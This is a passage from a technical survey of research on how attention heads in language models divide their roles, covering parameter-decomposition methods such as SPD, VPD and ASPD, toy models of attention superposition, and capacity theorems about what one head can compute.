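In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences with a method called ACC++. They split a head's input by source and singular direction, so that each candidate signal was what one earlier component wrote along one direction. For a given attention decision, they ranked the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removed them in that order until the weight fell below a threshold. Most of the selected signals used a single singular direction.

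The method also works on models that rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, as many recent ones do. In those models, the effective QK matrix varies with the distance between tokens. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead, so each head has a single QK matrix to decompose.

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 received very different signals depending on the order of the names in an IOI prompt. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, "Justin", so the head can't use that signal and relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

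This shows that a head can respond to different directions in different contexts. But the head copies the recipient's name in both contexts, so this is better evidence for one role with two triggers than for two roles. The result resembles the two matches that Kamath and colleagues found behind the completion of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue".

Franco, Rohr and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages when they compared IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, which suggests that shared heads read some signals specific to each language. Here too, all the circuits perform the same task.

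The researchers used a language model to describe each signal and judge whether the description fit. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fit the texts that activated it significantly more often than random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63 percent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The low figure for Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three, makes it uncertain how well single directions describe heads in bigger models, though the models also differ in ways other than size.

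## Decomposing all the weights into parts that can be switched off

SVD allows no more pieces than a matrix has rank, and the pieces must be orthogonal. Parameter decomposition drops both limits. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_cv_c^{\top}$$

Here $v_c$ is a reading direction and $u_c$ a writing direction, and $C$ can exceed the rank of $W$. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. Training optimizes for one in which the network needs only a few subcomponents on any input, and removing any combination of the others doesn't change its output.

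In the matrix whose two roles SVD mixed, role A read the first coordinate and role B the second. If each role has its own subcomponent, B's contributes nothing when only A's trigger is present, and vice versa, so each trigger needs only one subcomponent. If the subcomponents are the singular directions instead, each trigger needs both. Training therefore favours the split by role. If the two triggers nearly always occurred together in varying strengths, both decompositions would need two subcomponents, and this criterion would not distinguish them.

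### From whole-network parts to rank-one subcomponents

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They treated all the weights of a network as one long vector and split it into parts that could each span every layer. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, but a single direction in weight space could represent it. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that use the fact, while on other inputs one could set the weights along it to zero.

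APD trains the parts to meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness.** The parts must add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** For each input, gradients estimate how much each part matters. The network built from only the *k* most important parts must reproduce the original output.
- **Simplicity.** A penalty on the singular values of the active parts keeps their rank low and limits the number of layers they span. Without it, the whole network would count as one valid part.

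APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors, but each part takes as much memory as the whole network. The results also depend heavily on *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a real model, and gradients often predict the effect of an ablation poorly.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method known as SPD. They split each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which are much cheaper. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one subcomponent of it needs only 1,536 numbers. They also replaced the gradients and the fixed *k* with a learned estimate of each subcomponent's causal importance *g*, a number between 0 and 1 that varies with the input. During training, a random mask multiplies each subcomponent:

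$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad r\text{ drawn evenly from }[0,1]$$

An importance of 1 keeps the subcomponent fully on, while an importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The network with masked weights must reproduce the original output, while a penalty on the importances *g* pushes them towards zero. A subcomponent can therefore keep a high importance only if masking it would change the output.

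Random masks also discourage feature splitting. Suppose a matrix copies every vector in some plane unchanged. Two subcomponents can represent this, but a decomposition could seem sparser by using a specialised subcomponent for each common input direction. If two of these directions are 60 degrees apart and the input lies along the first, the first subcomponent alone gives the right output. If the second is also on, it adds a vector half as long in its own direction, making the output 32 percent too long and turning it by 19 degrees. Switching off every unimportant subcomponent would hide this error, but random masks expose it. Cutting a necessary subcomponent into two halves does not make the decomposition sparser either, because the network would then need both.

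SPD recovered the mechanisms in the same three toy models and in two harder ones where APD struggled.

### What adversarial ablation adds

Random masks test typical combinations, in which many small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly removable subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. Random masks typically leave a total shift of about 0.3, but keeping only the ones that shift it up gives a total shift of 5.

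*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging masks and trains the decomposition to withstand them. The researchers found that when a decomposition was trained without this search, adversarial masks could make the decomposed model predict worse than chance.

However, it would be too strict to require a decomposition to withstand every possible mask. When a network packs more circuits into a layer than the layer has neurons, the inactive circuits produce a little random noise. A search tuned to a single input could add up that noise, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, even if the decomposition were right. When evaluating VPD, the researchers therefore applied the same adversarial choices to a whole batch of texts, so that the search had to find flaws common to many inputs.

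VPD's loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under the worst masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in its predictions under random masks |
| Importance | The number of subcomponents necessary at each token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are necessary at many tokens |
| Remainder | Weights missing from the sum of the subcomponents |

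The remainder is $\Delta=W-\sum_cu_cv_c^{\top}$. Including it makes the sum exact, but the masks can always remove it, so it should do no useful work.

The frequency term matters most for splitting roles, because a rank-one subcomponent can itself have two. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions. A subcomponent took part in one computation when the input pointed along its reading direction and in an unrelated one when the input pointed the opposite way. The importance term gives no reason to separate them. If a subcomponent is necessary at *n* tokens in a batch, the frequency term is roughly proportional to

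$$n\log_2(1+n)$$

One subcomponent that is necessary at 200 tokens adds about 1,530 to the penalty. Splitting it into two, each necessary at a different 100 tokens, reduces that to about 1,332.

The method does not always separate roles correctly. In the finished decomposition, one MLP subcomponent responded to female names and text about women, but also to scientific writing. The penalty can also favour splits that are too fine. If a general name detector detects male and female names along orthogonal directions, splitting it in two lowers the frequency term even though one rule covers both.

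Using adversarial masks also greatly changes the circuit found for a task. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction with everything else switched off. Six were enough, and raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversarial search could turn other subcomponents partly or fully back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the selection included adversarial masks, it gave a set of 150 subcomponents, and the probability was 0.443 in the same kind of test.

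The six subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female and that a pronoun is likely after "lost", but they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. The same objection applies to the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained on singular directions without an adversarial search, because a set of directions that can perform a task alone may be much smaller than the set the model uses.

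### How well the subcomponents reproduce a language model

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Each layer has six heads of 128 dimensions and an MLP block with 3,072 neurons. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in these layers together. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token.

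The table shows how well different versions of the decomposed model predict text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
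| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents add up to almost the whole model, but those marked as important do not account for all its behaviour. Removing certain combinations of the others also changes the model's predictions. An adversarial search for such combinations produced a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The researchers think the decomposition could be much more robust, but they do not know how robust it needs to be.

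They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. VPD harmed predictions less, whether they matched the methods on active units per matrix, active units per block or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final predictions and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained all the methods on the same objectives, this advantage disappeared, although VPD still performed more consistently than the transcoders on an objective it had not been trained for.

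The results on feature splitting are clearer. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them. The number of subcomponents in use is therefore less arbitrary than the number of dictionary features, though it still depends on the penalties.

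VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders in a test where a language model had to pick the odd text out of five. This result required ignoring importances below 0.1, because texts with weaker importances were much harder to interpret.

For a single neuron, the decomposition divides the reading weights exactly, apart from the remainder. If $u_{c,i}$ is the entry for neuron *i* in a subcomponent's writing vector, the neuron's reading direction is

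$$r_i=\sum_cu_{c,i}\,v_c+\text{remainder}$$

A neuron that responds to both dogs and violins could receive the dog signal from one subcomponent and the violin signal from another. As with DUNE, both signals still pass through the same nonlinearity, so removing one can change how the neuron responds to the other. Each subcomponent also feeds many neurons. The researchers have some preliminary evidence that subcomponents interact in fairly simple ways inside neurons, but they call it far from definitive.

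### Pairs of query and key subcomponents

VPD decomposes the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, and does the same with the key weights. A query subcomponent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes a separate vector into each head's query space. Substituting the two sums into the attention score of head *h* gives

$$s^h_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\bigl(u^h_c\cdot R_\tau u^h_{c'}\bigr)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

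Here *c* runs over query subcomponents and *c′* over key subcomponents, leaving out the remainders. $R_\tau$ is the rotation of queries and keys for two tokens a distance τ apart. The middle factor gives the strength of the match and the outer factors depend on the text, as in the sum over pairs of dictionary features. Unlike in that sum, the match also varies with the distance between the tokens.

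There are also far fewer terms to examine. Layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs in each head.

Each of these query and key subcomponents spans multiple heads. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that the computations span heads. VPD starts from matrices that join all the heads, and no term in its loss rewards a subcomponent for staying within one.

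### One query subcomponent in two behaviours

Head 1 in layer 1 (L1H1) is the model's clearest previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the token just before the current one. Two pairs of subcomponents appear to guide much of its attention, and both pairs include query subcomponent 316.

| Behaviour | Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Tokens where the key subcomponent is important |
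|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | 316 | 329 | 99.8% |
| Attending to syntax boundaries | 316 | 119 | 16% |

Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7 percent of tokens. Its match with key subcomponent 329 is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative at longer ones, so together they favour recent tokens whatever those tokens are. Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". Its match with 316 is generally strongest at longer distances.

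The shared query subcomponent limits how one can separate the two behaviours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pair 316–329 adds 3 to the score of the previous token and the pair 316–119 adds 2 to the score of a comma further back:

| Subcomponent removed | Score of the previous token | Score of the comma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Query 316 | 0 | 0 |
| Key 329 | 0 | 2 |
| Key 119 | 3 | 0 |

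Removing the query subcomponent destroys both behaviours, but removing either key subcomponent leaves the other score intact. The behaviours should therefore be separable on the key side, except that they still compete in the softmax.

The experiments test only part of this prediction. When the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing subcomponent 316 noticeably changed average attention to recent tokens. It sharply reduced that attention in every head where it had been high. Subtracting the contribution of the pair 316–329 from the attention scores had the same effect on the prompts they examined. The researchers call this strong evidence that the pair produces previous-token behaviour in several heads at once.

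For syntax boundaries, the paper reports how strongly the pair 316–119 interacts and how much it contributes to attention on example texts. It does not report whether previous-token behaviour remains after removing 119, or whether attention to boundaries remains after removing 329, so the separation is still a prediction from the weights.

Some indirect causal evidence suggests that 119 matters. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The researchers used adversarial masks to find the subcomponents necessary for this prediction. The set includes query subcomponent 316 at "v", both key subcomponents, 329 and 119, at "<", and only 329 at the comma. Since the selection penalises unnecessary subcomponents, 119 probably helps the model find the open bracket. But this also shows the two behaviours working together to draw attention to the same token for the same prediction.

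The behaviours may even be two terms of one rule. Query subcomponent 316 is almost always on, so its activation carries very little information about the current token. The head adds a nearly constant preference for recent tokens to another for boundary tokens. One could describe this as "attend to recent tokens, and give extra weight to punctuation". However, the two preferences respond to different properties and change differently with distance, which supports treating them as two roles.

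The boundary pair's role in L1H1 is also uncertain. In the weights, the pair's match is strongest at longer distances in several heads, including L1H1, but in the example texts the researchers mostly saw it make L1H1 attend from a boundary token to that same token. L1H0 and L1H5 attended to boundaries a few tokens back, and L1H4 to boundaries many tokens back. A single pair of subcomponents can act at different distances in different heads because it gives each head its own query and key vectors.

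### A narrower trigger with two overlapping matches

Another query subcomponent in layer 1, number 308, is a better example of a conditional behaviour. It responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". Most of its weight is in L1H3, with some in L1H5. It matches key subcomponent 218, which responds to "it", and key subcomponent 485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

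Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most of these verbs, but it is usually causally important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. In "she is", no key matches it, so it has little effect on attention. A list of the texts that activate 308 would therefore make it look like a general verb detector, while its causal importance suggests a narrower role in constructions such as "it is" and "there is".

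The matches are imprecise, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key subcomponents also overlap in function. Both respond to "it", and mostly the same value subcomponents are important alongside them, though one value subcomponent is associated only with 485. This looks more like one role with two slightly different matches than two unrelated roles, even though the weights contain two distinct pairs.

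### What the heads copy

Heads that share one attention behaviour might copy the same information or divide the information between them. To investigate this, the researchers measured the similarity between the OV circuits' reading subspaces for each pair of heads and, separately, between their writing subspaces. They gave more weight to directions along which real activations vary and compared the results with those for random matrices.

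For previous-token behaviour, the heads' reading subspaces were about as similar to each other as random subspaces are, or slightly less, while their writing subspaces were about as similar as random ones or slightly more. The researchers say this weakly suggests that the heads read different information, perhaps because one head cannot carry all of it. This offers a possible reason why behaviours span multiple heads, which the transcoder evidence indicated but did not explain. However, the differences from chance were small.

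The results for syntax boundaries were similar. Where key subcomponent 119 is important, at least 17 value subcomponents tend to be important too, and they are spread over several heads.

These comparisons are between heads, so they do not show whether L1H1's two roles write along different directions. As with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the OV circuit receives only the attended token. If L1H1 attends to a comma, it writes the same vector whether key subcomponent 329 or 119 raised the attention score. The two roles can therefore differ in effect only by directing attention to different tokens.

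VPD also does not assemble query, key, value and output subcomponents into a complete role. It can group subcomponents that are important at the same token, but a query subcomponent often acts at one token while its matching key subcomponent acts at another. The grouping method cannot detect such pairs, so the researchers traced them by hand in L1H1.

### Rewriting one subcomponent

A subcomponent is part of the weights, so one can edit it directly. The researchers did this to change how the model completes emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in the output weights of the layer 2 MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They kept the reading direction of one subcomponent and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face.

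The edit depended on the subcomponent distinguishing colons in emoticons from other colons. A rule based on the character alone would not have worked, because colons have many other uses.

The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA fine-tuning of the same matrix, using examples of text around emoticons. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit for the same effect on emoticons. With ten examples, LoRA still caused less change in the text around emoticons, but more across text in general. Hand editing may therefore help when examples are scarce. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a task with a few dedicated subcomponents, and a role that shares its subcomponents with others would be harder to rewrite.

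### Removing a query-key pair in GPT-2 small

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, developed a variant for larger models, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). It ties each subcomponent to one feature of a sparse autoencoder. The subcomponent is on when the feature is active and off otherwise. If *x* is a matrix's input, *r* is a nearby residual stream vector and *g* holds the feature activations, training minimises

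$$\mathcal L=\Bigl\lVert Wx-\sum_{c:\,g_c>0}(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c\Bigr\rVert^2+\lVert r-D(g)\rVert^2$$

where *D* is the autoencoder's decoder. The first term compares the matrix's real output with the output of the active subcomponents. The second makes the features describe the residual stream.

ASPD does not require the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added versions of these requirements to a closely related method, most of its scores got worse. Without these requirements, however, an ASPD subcomponent may not be an exact part of the weight matrix, so subtracting it could introduce something new as well as remove something.

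The researchers decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents and examined the indirect object identification (IOI) prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 8.6 attends from the final "to" to the second "John", which helps prevent later heads from repeating that name. A query subcomponent for prepositions and a key subcomponent for names and pronouns contribute strongly to this attention. The key subcomponent responds more strongly when a name appears for the second time. Deleting both subcomponents from the weights substantially reduced the head's attention to "John".

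Head 4.11, a previous-token head, is more direct evidence on whether a head contains separate parts. Cao and colleagues found two groups of subcomponents behind its attention from "went" to the preceding "John". One group is active on nearly every token of the prompt, while the other matches "follows a name" on the query side with "name" on the key side. Deleting the name-matching group changed this attention more than deleting the general one did. The head therefore seems to combine a general preference for the previous token with a match for names, much as L1H1 combines recency with syntax boundaries. Both groups still lead to the same behaviour, attending to the previous token.

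These experiments measured attention patterns on one prompt. They show that the deleted subcomponents support the attention in question, but they don't show that the heads can still perform their other roles after the edit.

Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that some mechanisms remain too broad. In induction head 5.5, they found a match between "name" and "token that follows a name", and deleting it removed the induction pattern. But "and" follows "Mary" in the prompt, just as "went" follows the first "John", so this match alone does not explain why the second "John" attends to "went". The head must also distinguish one name from another, and the decomposition contained no subcomponent for "token after John". Several other subcomponents seemed to respond to the same thing, perhaps because of feature splitting, where one feature is divided unnecessarily into several.

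### What limits larger models

The largest model in which researchers have decomposed all the attention and MLP weights for these studies is GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters:

| Method | Largest application | Subcomponents or parts |
|---|---|---|
| APD | Toy models | Parts that can span the whole network |
| SPD | Toy models, and later one layer of GPT-2 small | Rank-one |
| VPD | All layers of a 67-million-parameter model | Rank-one, tested with adversarial masks |
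| ASPD | All layers of GPT-2 small, and one matrix of Qwen3-8B | Rank-one, tied to features |

Much of VPD's computation goes into estimating causal importance. The network that does this takes activations from every layer of the model being decomposed as input, and has eight transformer layers. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as that model has. Each training step also includes several steps of adversarial search, which require more passes through the model.

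Cao and colleagues also blame VPD's learning signal. VPD scores subcomponents by their effect on the final predictions, so in a deep model the signal has to pass back through many layers. They tested VPD on one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, again using the odd-text test. With VPD's subcomponents, the language model succeeded 20 percent of the time for Gemma and 22 percent for Qwen, where chance is 20 percent. With ASPD's, it succeeded 62 and 57 percent of the time.

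Adding a local signal to VPD raised its scores only to 25 and 24 percent, so the distance to the output does not fully explain the gap. Some of the gap may also come from tuning, since VPD has many settings and Cao and colleagues used the same main loss weights for it in all their models. Their results show that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but they don't rule out that it could work there.

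ASPD's edits are also less selective than its interpretability scores might suggest. When the researchers deleted the subcomponents of Qwen3-8B with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature, about 5 percent of the total change in feature activations fell on that feature. This share was 6.7 times as large as when they deleted random subcomponents, but the other 95 percent of the change was spread over the rest of the dictionary.

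The VPD researchers suggest, but have not tested, decomposing a model using only the kind of text under study, which would take less compute. This could make it practical to split a particular head in a larger model. However, the decomposition would find only the roles that the head performs on that text, so researchers would still need to survey its behaviour on other text.

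## Small models and proofs that show when roles must share a head

Nobody knows the true roles in a language model, which is a problem for all these methods. Researchers can avoid it by training small transformers on artificial data whose structure they chose, or by proving what a head can and cannot do.

### Separate subspaces, shared heads

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built artificial sequences from five small random processes, or factors, that run side by side. At each step, three factors each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. The model receives each combination as a single token, with nothing to indicate that the token has parts. The vocabulary has 3³ × 4² = 432 of these tokens plus a start marker.

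To predict the next token, the model has to track the hidden state of all five factors. Tracking them separately takes two dimensions each, or 10 in total, while tracking every joint combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained transformers used about 10, with each factor in its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions did much the same.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that five orthogonal subspaces need not correspond to five separate circuits in transformers trained on factored processes. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with other heads to update one factor, and some contributed to several factors at once.

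This freedom exists because the residual stream receives only the sum of the heads' outputs. As a simplified case, suppose head *h* multiplies whatever it moves into factor *n*'s subspace by a number $c_{hn}$. The update to factor *n* at token *t* is then

$$u^n_t=\sum_{s\le t}\Bigl(\sum_h c_{hn}A^h_{ts}\Bigr)v^n_s$$

where $v^n_s$ is the information about factor *n* at token *s*. Correct prediction fixes the sum in brackets for each factor. It does not fix the individual attention patterns or multipliers.

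For example, suppose two factors need different weights on the last three tokens:

| Attention pattern | Current token | One back | Two back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for factor A | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Needed for factor B | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Average of the two | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The obvious solution is one head per factor, but the first head could instead have A's pattern and the second the average of A's and B's patterns. The first head alone then updates A, and B's update is twice the second head's output minus the first's (for example, 2 × 0.59 − 0.46 = 0.72). The predictions are identical, but the first head now contributes to both updates, and the second head's pattern matches neither factor's.

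The first head writes the outputs of its two roles into orthogonal subspaces, so a researcher can project out either one. But both roles use the same attention pattern, so any edit to the queries or keys changes both.

The paper's remedy is effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits send to each subspace. In the simplified case, the sum in brackets plays this role and is the same for both solutions. The paper reports that effective subspace attention can match the theoretical prediction even when the individual attention maps are illegible.

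### What decides which heads are shared

According to the same paper, the outcome depends on the data's spectrum, the number of heads and the course of training. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the process that generates the data. These eigenvalues determine how quickly old information goes out of date.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a single factor with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, so a token's evidence about the current state is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* per step. With *x* = 0.15 that factor is 0.55, and the trained model's attention decayed with distance at this rate, almost regardless of which tokens were in the input. If *x* is above one third, the factor is negative and a token's influence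 alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the model has to combine several heads to reproduce this alternation.

Simplex, the research group where some of these researchers work, published predictions for two factors of this kind before running the experiment:

| Eigenvalues | Heads predicted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | One pattern suits both factors |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | Each rate of decay needs its own pattern |
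| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | The alternating factor needs two heads of its own |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | One head covers even distances for both factors, the other covers odd distances |

The third prediction is not a strict minimum. At distance *n*, ½(0.7)ⁿ + (−0.3)ⁿ is always positive, so a head could have attention weights proportional to it. Subtracting the right multiple of a head with the pattern 0.7ⁿ would leave (−0.3)ⁿ, so two heads could be enough. The spectrum narrows the possible solutions but doesn't determine which one training finds.

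Heads also match known structure only loosely in a model trained on Sudoku. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined the model's attention on 6,400 puzzles. Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on one box, one horizontal band or one vertical stack. But some attended across a whole band with extra weight on one box, and several heads jointly covered some of these regions.

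### Toy models of attention superposition

The first toy models of attention superposition used skip-trigrams, rules in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. "Keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are two such rules, and they conflict within a single head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer models trained on more conflicting rules than they had heads. The models spread each rule over at least two heads.

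At the time, the researchers did not know what algorithm the heads were using. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explain it for a simpler model with two heads. Applied to the "keep" example, it works like this:

| Context | First head | Second head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | Attends to "in", promotes "mind" | Attends to "keep", writes nothing | "mind" |
| "in" without "keep" | Attends to "in", promotes "mind" | Attends to "in", cancels "mind" | No preference |

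Two heads can handle many rules this way without error, as long as all the rules start with the same token. This made the researchers unsure that "superposition" was the right word. Having more rules than heads is evidence of superposition only if each rule needs its own head, but here the heads jointly compute one condition, whether "keep" is present. The trained models were less tidy, with each head handling a subset of the rules.

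The toy model in Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* (2023) spreads a behaviour across heads for a different reason. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, drawn from 1 to 4, and the correct answer depends on the pair. The correct output for a head attending to a 3 therefore depends on a token it isn't attending to.

The model's two heads solve this problem by ranking the numbers in opposite orders. The first ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second 1, 4, 3, 2, and each attends to the highest-ranked number in the sequence. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so it can promote every pair that includes a 3 except the one with a 2. The second head attends to the 4 and promotes every pair that includes a 4 except the one with a 1. The only pair both heads promote is the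 correct one, 3 and 4.

But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task, by attending to both signal tokens and promoting every pair that contains either one. The two heads had five dimensions each and still split the task, so a behaviour spread over several heads doesn't prove that one head was too small to do it.

Anthropic's toy model from January 2024, in which two heads imitate five, comes closer to superposition in the usual sense. The researchers generated five target heads with random, sparse attention patterns and OV circuits. The model learned two mixing weights for each target, which form a vector $m_i$, and used the same weights to combine the patterns and the OV circuits. Multiplying this out gives the output

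$$\sum_{i,j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,A^iW^j_{OV}\,x$$

The terms with *i* = *j* are the five behaviours the model should reproduce. The other terms are errors, in which one target's attention pattern moves another target's information. They would vanish if all five vectors were at right angles to each other, but a plane can contain only two mutually perpendicular directions. If the OV circuits are sparse, most of the error terms are zero anyway, because the attended token usually contains nothing for the wrong circuit to copy. This probably explains why Anthropic tended not to see superposition when the OV circuits were dense.

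The model receives the five attention patterns ready-made and can combine them with negative weights, which a real head's softmax does not allow. Jermyn and colleagues built the same assumption into the transcoders they used to look for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model, so their results there do not independently confirm the toy model. Greenspan and Wynroe first set out to study the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small, but turned to a toy model because that task was an awkward mix of simple and complicated. They thought it plausible that real models use opposite rankings in a messier form, and left the search for examples to later work.

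### When one head can't serve two tasks

One attention head can easily find the smallest number in a list by giving small numbers much more attention than large ones, or find the largest by doing the reverse. Hsu and Xu (2026) proved in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* that doing both with one head takes far more resources.

Their theorem concerns lists of *n* whole numbers from 1 to *M*. The head has a single query, and its value vectors have *d* dimensions, a length of at most ℓ, and entries that are multiples of $2^{-p}$. One linear classifier must read the minimum from the head's output and another the maximum, with no errors on any list. This is possible only if

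$$d\,(1+p+\log_2\ell)\;\ge\;\min\Bigl\{\bigl\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\bigr\rfloor,\ \bigl\lfloor\tfrac{n-1}{2}\bigr\rfloor\Bigr\}$$

The left side roughly measures how much information a value vector can hold. The theorem places no restrictions on the queries and keys, so it holds however good the attention scores are.

The proof relies on the head giving each number a single weight, whichever task the output is for. By a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, if *M* numbers with different weights are listed in increasing order, at least $1+\sqrt{M-1}$ of them, not necessarily adjacent, have weights that steadily rise or steadily fall. If the weights rise, the smallest of these numbers gets the least attention, so its value vector has to stand out from all the others for the classifier to detect it. If they fall, the same applies to the largest. Either way, many value vectors have to be distinguishable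 from one another, which takes many dimensions or high precision.

Two heads, one for each task, need only about 8 ln *M* dimensions each. With a million possible numbers and long enough lists, the left side must be at least about 1,000 for a single head that does both tasks, or about 490 for each of two separate heads. With 100 million numbers, the figures are 10,000 and 680. An ordinary head with 64 dimensions and 16 bits per entry reaches about 1,000, so the theorem rules out little for tasks of everyday size. The theorem also requires exact answers and linear classifiers, but in a real transformer an MLP block can process the head's output.

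Hsu and Xu's second result is that a linear classifier can't compute exclusive-or (XOR) from the output of a single head that ignores position, whatever the dimension or precision. XOR of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors for 0 and 1, so its outputs for mixed inputs always lie on the line between its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear classifier can separate either end of that line from the rest, which is enough to compute AND or OR, but it can't separate the middle from both ends. Two heads are enough to compute XOR. For *n* bits, where XOR is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial applied to their output must be at least *n*, and Hsu and Xu show that this is also enough.

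### Why many small heads still hold many relations

Dividing attention among more heads can help even when no two tasks conflict. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asked how many arbitrary relations of the form "item *i* attends to item *j*" one layer can store if its total key dimension, the number of heads times the key dimension of each, is fixed. With *m* items, *m′* relations and a residual stream of $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, the total must grow at least in proportion to

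$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

Many heads help when there are far more items than stream dimensions, so that the items' vectors overlap. Each relation stored in a head then adds a little noise to the scores of the other relations in that head. Spreading the relations over many small heads reduces this noise because each head stores fewer of them. This works even if every item has only one target and so never needs to attend to several places at once.

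Using many small heads helps only if the heads compete. Adler's main model takes the highest score from any head, which keeps noise in the other heads from adding up. If the layer simply added the scores, many small heads would be equivalent to one large one. Adler proved a similar guarantee for softmax attention in the single-target case, and the advantage persisted in a full one-layer transformer block trained with GPT-2's token embeddings. The theory covers only where heads attend, not what they copy.

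Having many heads does not give each relation its own head. In the single-target case, the best number of heads grows in proportion to *m*/$d_{\text{model}}$, so the number of relations per head grows with $d_{\text{model}}$ and can reach the hundreds. The relations are arbitrary, so no general rule covers them, and limited capacity therefore favours heads with many unrelated triggers, while Hsu and Xu's theorem suggests that roles with opposite attention preferences are most worth moving to different heads.

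### Two modes that move apart during training

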